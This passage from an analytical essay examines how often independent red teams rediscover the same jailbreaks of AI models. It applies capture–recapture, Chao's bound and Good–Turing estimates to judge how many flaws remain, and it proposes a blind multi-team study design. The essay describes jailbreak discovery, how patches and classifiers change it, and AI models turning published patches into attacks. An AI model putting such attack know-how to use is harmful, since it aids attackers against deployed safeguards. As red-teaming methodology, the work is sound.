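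This also explains how better safeguards could either raise or lower agreement. The earlier calculation from 0DIN's collection, in which better safeguards made matches more frequent, treated all the working jailbreaks as equally likely to come first. Under that assumption, removing most of them could only raise P₂. When a few vulnerabilities dominate a long list, fixing those few lowers P₂.

### What a patch leaves behind

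The formula assumes that a patch removes exactly one vulnerability and leaves the relative rates of the others unchanged. Real patches can do less. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Herr and colleagues describe a 2015 patch for a serious flaw in the part of Android that processes media files. Many related flaws survived it, and several of those had more than one finder.

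A patch can also block more jailbreaks than the formula assumes. Anthropic's new classifier against the Amazon technique also blocked harmless requests more often, so it may well have blocked other jailbreaks too. P₂ would fall faster than in the table if those jailbreaks were similar to the dominant one, but it could rise if the classifier instead blocked many of the minor alternatives.

People can also learn where to look for flaws from a published patch. Bagnall notes that AI models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack, which is a reason for everyone to install a fix at the same time. Lbath and colleagues report demonstrations of AI models doing this within hours. Two attackers who study the same patch may then start with the same ideas when they look for related flaws.

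A flaw that stays unpatched for longer gives a second person more time to find it, so the speed of patching affects how many matches people can observe. In Chromium, developers took an average of 81 days to patch flaws in the version for ordinary users, where the rediscovery rate was 8.63%. They took 12 days in development versions, where the rate was 4.26%. In Firefox, the development versions had both the longer average patching time (103 days compared with 74) and the higher rediscovery rate (12.37% compared with 9.27%). Atefi and colleagues point out that the number of people searching also differed, so patching time alone can't explain these differences.

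If red teams work in sequence and the developer fixes one team's jailbreak before the next team starts, the second team cannot report it. The two lists will then differ even if both teams would have found that jailbreak first. To measure agreement, the developer has to give both teams the same unpatched version and keep each team's findings from the other until both have finished.

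## What can agreement between red teams say about the flaws nobody has found?

If several red teams keep reporting the same flaws, a developer may conclude that few others remain. Ecologists use similar reasoning to count animals, in a method called capture–recapture. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) gives the example of someone who catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and lets them go. A week later, the same person catches 62 frogs, six of them banded. If bands are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6 frogs, or about 424. This formula is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Geer recommends a version corrected for small samples, which gives 377.

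A flaw on the first team's list corresponds to a banded frog. Suppose the first team reports 20 flaws, the second reports 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so five remain unfound. The small-sample correction lowers the total only slightly, to 29.5.

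This calculation assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch. When a few vulnerabilities dominate, that assumption is badly wrong, and the calculation always underestimates how many flaws remain unfound.

### When a few flaws are easy to find

Suppose a model has ten easy flaws, each of which a team finds with probability 0.9, and 200 hard ones, each of which it finds with probability 0.02. On average a team finds nine easy flaws and four hard ones, 13 in all. Two independent teams share 8.1 easy flaws on average but only 0.08 hard ones, about 8.2 in all. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total number of flaws is then 13 × 13 / 8.2, or about 21, but the true number is 210. The two teams together find about 18 flaws, so a developer relying on the estimate would think that about three remained when there were about 192.

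More generally, if pᵢ is the probability that a team finds flaw i during its search, the estimate is roughly

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)² / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

This equals n if all the probabilities are the same and is smaller otherwise. When searches are so short that they usually miss even the easiest flaw, the probabilities are proportional to the discovery weights, and the expression becomes 1/P₂. The overlap between two short searches therefore estimates the effective number of vulnerabilities, which can be very small even when there are many vulnerabilities.

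Longer searches don't necessarily increase the fraction of flaws that two teams share. Suppose the discovery rates have a power-law tail with α below 1 and the supply of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. A team that searches for time t finds roughly as many different flaws as there are flaws with rates above 1/t, and that number grows as t^α. Two independent teams with the same rates cover as much ground as one team that searches for twice as long. So if each finds D flaws, together they find 2^α × D different flaws and share (2 − 2^α) × D. The shared fraction, 2 − 2^α, stays the same however long both teams search.

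At α = 0.5, the teams share 59% of each list, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate implies that they have found 83% of the flaws between them. That percentage would be the same after a day or a year, even with thousands of flaws still undiscovered.

One remedy is to sort flaws by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. Geer attributes this advice to a 1993 simulation study by Vander Wiel and Votta, who added that each group must be large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of its flaws. In the example, the hard group alone would give 4 × 4 / 0.08 = 200, which is correct. But 0.08 is the average number of hard flaws two teams share. In about 92% of cases they would share none, so there would be no estimate. We would need six teams to expect at least one match among the hard flaws.

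In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) propose estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. They found that this gave much less error than estimating the whole population. A developer could then say that the teams had probably found nearly all the flaws that a similar team would find at least half the time. That statement would be useful, and true in the example, but it leaves out the 200 hard flaws.

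### Chao's lower bound

Another option is to estimate the minimum number of flaws rather than the total. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound that depends mainly on the rarest finds. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, explains that nearly all the information about undiscovered species comes from those found only once or twice.

For t teams that found S different flaws, the bound is

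S + ((t − 1)/t) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

where Q₁ is the number of flaws that exactly one team found and Q₂ is the number that exactly two teams found. With two lists of equal length, this is the same number as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The developer in the example would still calculate 21, but would read it as "at least 21", which is correct. Adding teams makes the bound much more informative:

| Teams | Different flaws found, on average | Chao's bound, from average counts |
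| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 22 | 39 |
| 5 | 29 | 192 |
| 10 | 47 | 210 |

With two teams, most of the flaws in Q₁ and Q₂ are easy. By the fifth team, nearly every easy flaw has been found at least three times, so the hard flaws determine the bound. The five-team figure is unstable because, on average, fewer than one flaw is found exactly twice. If two flaws were, the bound would fall to about 97.

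The bound reaches the true total with ten teams only because all the hard flaws in the example are equally hard to find. Böhme cites a proof that the formula is accurate when the rarest species are about equally rare. If the model also had 2,000 flaws that each team finds with probability 0.0001, ten teams would give a bound of about 230 against a true total of 2,210. That is still a valid lower bound, but the data would not show how far it was below the true total.

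### Overlap that comes from somewhere else

Shared tools also make the estimated total too small. Suppose a model has 100 equally hard flaws and each team finds 10% of them. Two independent teams share one flaw on average, which gives the correct estimate of 10 × 10 / 1 = 100. If both teams also run a public toolkit that finds the same ten flaws, each team reports 19 flaws on average and they share 10.9, so the estimate drops to 19 × 19 / 10.9, or about 33.

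Specialisation has the opposite effect. Suppose the 100 flaws fall equally into two areas, and each team finds 30% of the flaws in its own area and 5% in the other's. On average, each team reports 17.5 flaws and 1.5 of them appear in both reports, so the estimate is 204, about twice the true number. Two red teams that differ in skills but share a toolkit could produce an estimate that is too high, too low or right by chance.

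A developer who patches the flaws one team finds before the next team starts can't use overlap, but Geer describes an alternative. If a first hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond and an equally long second hunt catches only 57, the estimated original population is 78² / (78 − 57), or about 290. Unequal difficulty distorts this method just as much. In the example with ten easy and 200 hard flaws, the second team would find 4.8 flaws after the patch, and the formula would again give an estimate of 21.

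Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, examined when capture–recapture can be trusted in a related problem. AI agents take actions that several logs should record, but each log loses some. The overlap between the logs can be used to estimate how many actions none of them recorded. In the main test, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that delivered two of the logs, both at the same time. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on, raised this to 269. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs for technical reasons.)

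Several of Theodoro's six conditions for a reliable count also apply to red teams. Someone must be able to match records exactly, and at least one source must be of a different kind from the others. That source must also be as likely to find what the similar sources all miss as it is to find anything else. In a red-teaming exercise, it might be a staff review of the safeguards or a record of real attacks.

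The estimate doesn't show when a condition has failed. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that weren't visible in the final state. The 95% interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number less than 19% of the time.

Theodoro also tried intervals that allow for limited dependence, measured by an odds ratio that multiplies the estimate of how many items everyone missed. In the example with lists of 20 and 15, the estimate of five missing flaws would become ten at an odds ratio of 2, the highest value Theodoro tried. But with ten easy and 200 hard flaws, the odds ratio would have to be about 68 to give the true total. An allowance that works for logs could be far too small for red teams, and the right size can't be determined from the teams' lists alone.

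### The chance that the next find is new

A developer may care less about the total than about whether further testing will turn up anything new. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

f₁ / n

where n is the number of finds, including repeats, and f₁ is the number of flaws found exactly once. If 12 flaws appear once among 50 finds, the chance that the next find is new is about 12/50, or 0.24.

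This is because, if we shuffle the 50 finds, the last one is new only if none of the other 49 is the same flaw, which is true of 12 of the 50. The estimate assumes that the finds are independent draws with the same weights, but it needs no assumption about how many flaws there are or how their weights are distributed.

With 50 finds, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n finds, so the typical error here could be as large as 0.11. The chance could easily be 0.15 or 0.35. With 5,000 finds, the worst-case typical error would be about 0.01.

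The repeated code scans by Tal and colleagues show how this works on real data. The 161 findings outside the reference list recurred as follows:

| Runs in which a finding appeared | Number of findings |
| --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 80 |
| 2 of 5 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 22 |

These add up to 355 reports, of which 80 appeared only once, so about 23% of the findings in a sixth round of scans should be new. Chao's bound gives at least 268 distinct findings in total. Many may be false alarms, so this estimates what the models would report, not how many flaws the code contains.

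Repeated runs can agree with each other and still miss many of the same flaws. Counting only findings that matched the reference list, Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting found the same 25 flaws in all five runs. From those results, both Good–Turing and Lincoln–Petersen would estimate that no flaws remained, but the model's average recall was 68%, so it missed about a third of the reference flaws every time. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), which reports ten identical AI scans of one program, similarly says that repetition can recover flaws a scan missed by chance but can't make up for knowledge the scanner lacks.

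Böhme points out that these estimates apply only within the tester's search space, just as a net gives no information about animals small enough to slip through it. For red teams, the search space includes the languages they speak, the tools they own and the ideas that occur to them. A low Good–Turing figure means that these teams would probably find little new if they kept searching in the same way, but an attacker may search differently.

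### Why a low figure can hide a severe flaw

Even an attacker who searches exactly as the teams do can find something they missed. Suppose one severe flaw has a discovery weight of 0.001. The chance that the teams have missed it is 95% after 50 finds and still 37% after 1,000. If 1,000 attackers each make one find, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. A Good–Turing figure of 0.001 would be an excellent result for a red-teaming exercise, but a flaw like this could still be undiscovered.

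The estimate also gets less reliable in relative terms as the chance becomes small. An error of 0.001 hardly matters when the true chance is 0.24, but it is ten times a true chance of 0.0001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can guarantee a small percentage error without some assumption about the distribution. None of these formulas accounts for how severe a flaw is, which may have little to do with how easy it is to find.

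Developers also tend to check the figure repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which biases the result. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem for ordinary use. Their method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. Each test that produces nothing new increases the winnings, and each new failure reduces them. Large winnings are strong evidence that the chance is below the threshold, no matter when the developer checks.

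Li and colleagues tested the method on sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had helped sort failures into 538 categories. When every failure label was correct, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. To certify that the chance was below one in 10,000, a simple test at the 95% level would need about 30,000 sessions, even if no new failure appeared.

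The method also requires test inputs that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. Developers can sample ordinary coding tasks, but nobody knows the distribution future attackers will draw from. Li and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't cover jailbreaks without a further assumption about who will attack and how.

### Searches that change as they go

Red teams also build on their successes, so their discoveries are not independent draws. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it generated inputs. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and try variations of it. In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer had reached 70.5% of a program's code after ten minutes. The standard formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%.

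Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for greybox fuzzers. A tester who trusts them may stop a test that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The estimates are too low because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search gets closer to it. Similarly, a red team that has just found a promising approach may soon find many new flaws, even if its past record suggests otherwise.

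Correcting for this is difficult. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared three estimators designed for such fuzzers on eight programs. One underestimated by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the other two overestimated by factors of about 70 and 30.

Lee and Böhme also found a problem that would affect red teams' reports even if the search never changed. One test can reveal many new things at once, which inflates a count of one-off finds. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such find. For example, if the 12 one-off flaws all came from one of ten equally long red-teaming sessions, one session in ten produced something unique. The chance that the next session will do so is about 0.1, even though 12 of the 50 finds were unique.

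### More teams or more systems?

Agreement between red teams is better evidence of how concentrated discovery is than of how many flaws remain. Two teams provide little evidence of either, because comparing their first finds gives only one match or one miss. At the 95% confidence level, a match rules out only values of P₂, the probability of a match, below 0.05, and a miss rules out only values above 0.95. If rates follow a power law with α = 0.5, a new pair of teams would match with probability 2/3 if the first pair matched and 1/3 if it missed.

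More blind teams on the same system give a better estimate of that system's P₂. Ten teams form 45 pairs, and the share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate. Some pairs share a team, so the 45 pairs contain less information than 45 independent pairs would. In the earlier example with five vulnerabilities and a P₂ of 0.415, the typical error is 0.49 with two teams, 0.24 with five, 0.16 with ten and 0.11 with 20.

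Testing more systems gives a better estimate of the average P₂. The table compares ways to spend 40 team-tests, where one team-test is one team's attack on one system, when α = 0.5:

| Systems | Teams on each | Typical error in the average P₂ | Typical error in one system's P₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

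Using four teams on each of ten systems estimates the average almost as accurately as using two teams on each of 20. It also lets us measure how often a third team agrees with two that already match, which is impossible with only two teams per system.

If P₂ is non-self-averaging, even knowing the average P₂ exactly won't let a developer predict a new model's P₂ well. At α = 0.5, the prediction would typically be off by 0.29. The P₂ of the model's previous version may be a better guide, unless the developer has since patched a dominant vulnerability.

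### A study that could test for heavy tails

Geer suggested commissioning three or more independent penetration tests (simulated attacks) on the same target. A study of jailbreaks would need more teams and stricter rules.

Besides working blind on the same unpatched version, the teams should disclose their tools and the source of each idea. Researchers could then calculate P₂ with all finds and again without those that came from shared tools or published attacks. If most matches disappeared in the second calculation, the teams had agreed mostly because of what they shared.

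The researchers must fix the categories before they see any finds, because the estimate depends on them, and the people who sort the finds shouldn't know which team made them. For the ten breaks of Claude Fable 5.1 that relied on one general approach, the Good–Turing estimate is 1 if each text counts as its own category, since all ten are then one-offs, but 0 if the general approach is the category, since none is. Automatic rules can also sort finds wrongly. *Mjolnir* (2026), which describes AI agents that look for flaws in firmware, treats two reports as the same flaw if they point to the same file within ten lines of each other, and notes that this can merge separate bugs or split one bug in two.

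Teams should log every find in order, including repeats, along with their effort and failed attempts. Contests and bounties often discard duplicates, but all these formulas depend on them. The study should record each team's first and worst finds separately and include teams that find nothing in the results.

How many systems a study needs depends on which prediction it tests. One prediction is that P₂ varies between systems, as it should with a heavy tail. To test this, researchers could assign four teams to each system, split them into two pairs, and count how often the two teams match in both pairs. This would happen a quarter of the time if every system had a P₂ of 0.5, and a third of the time at α = 0.5. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 180 systems.

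More teams per system make this much easier. Suppose 20 teams test each of ten systems. If every system had a P₂ of 0.5, chance alone would give the measured match rates a standard deviation of at most about 0.15. With α = 0.5, the standard deviation would be about 0.30, which is easy to distinguish from 0.15. This design needs 200 team-tests, far too many to commission at 74 hours each, but a public contest with a few dozen serious participants per model could supply them.

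A large spread wouldn't be enough by itself, because some models may have fewer flaws than others. The logs can help separate the two explanations. If a model has only three vulnerabilities, teams match often but soon stop finding anything new. If discovery has a heavy tail with α = 0.5, teams also match often, but the number of different flaws found doubles each time total effort quadruples. Frequent matches and a list that keeps growing in this way would together be good evidence for a heavy tail, provided the teams' methods didn't change much.

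Another test for heavy tails is how often a third team finds the same vulnerability as two teams that already match. This would happen about 3% of the time with 100 vulnerabilities and exponential rates, but 25% of the time under a power law with α = 1.5. Match rates that are low and similar on every system would be evidence against heavy tails if third teams were also hardly more likely to agree with a matching pair than any two teams are to agree with each other.
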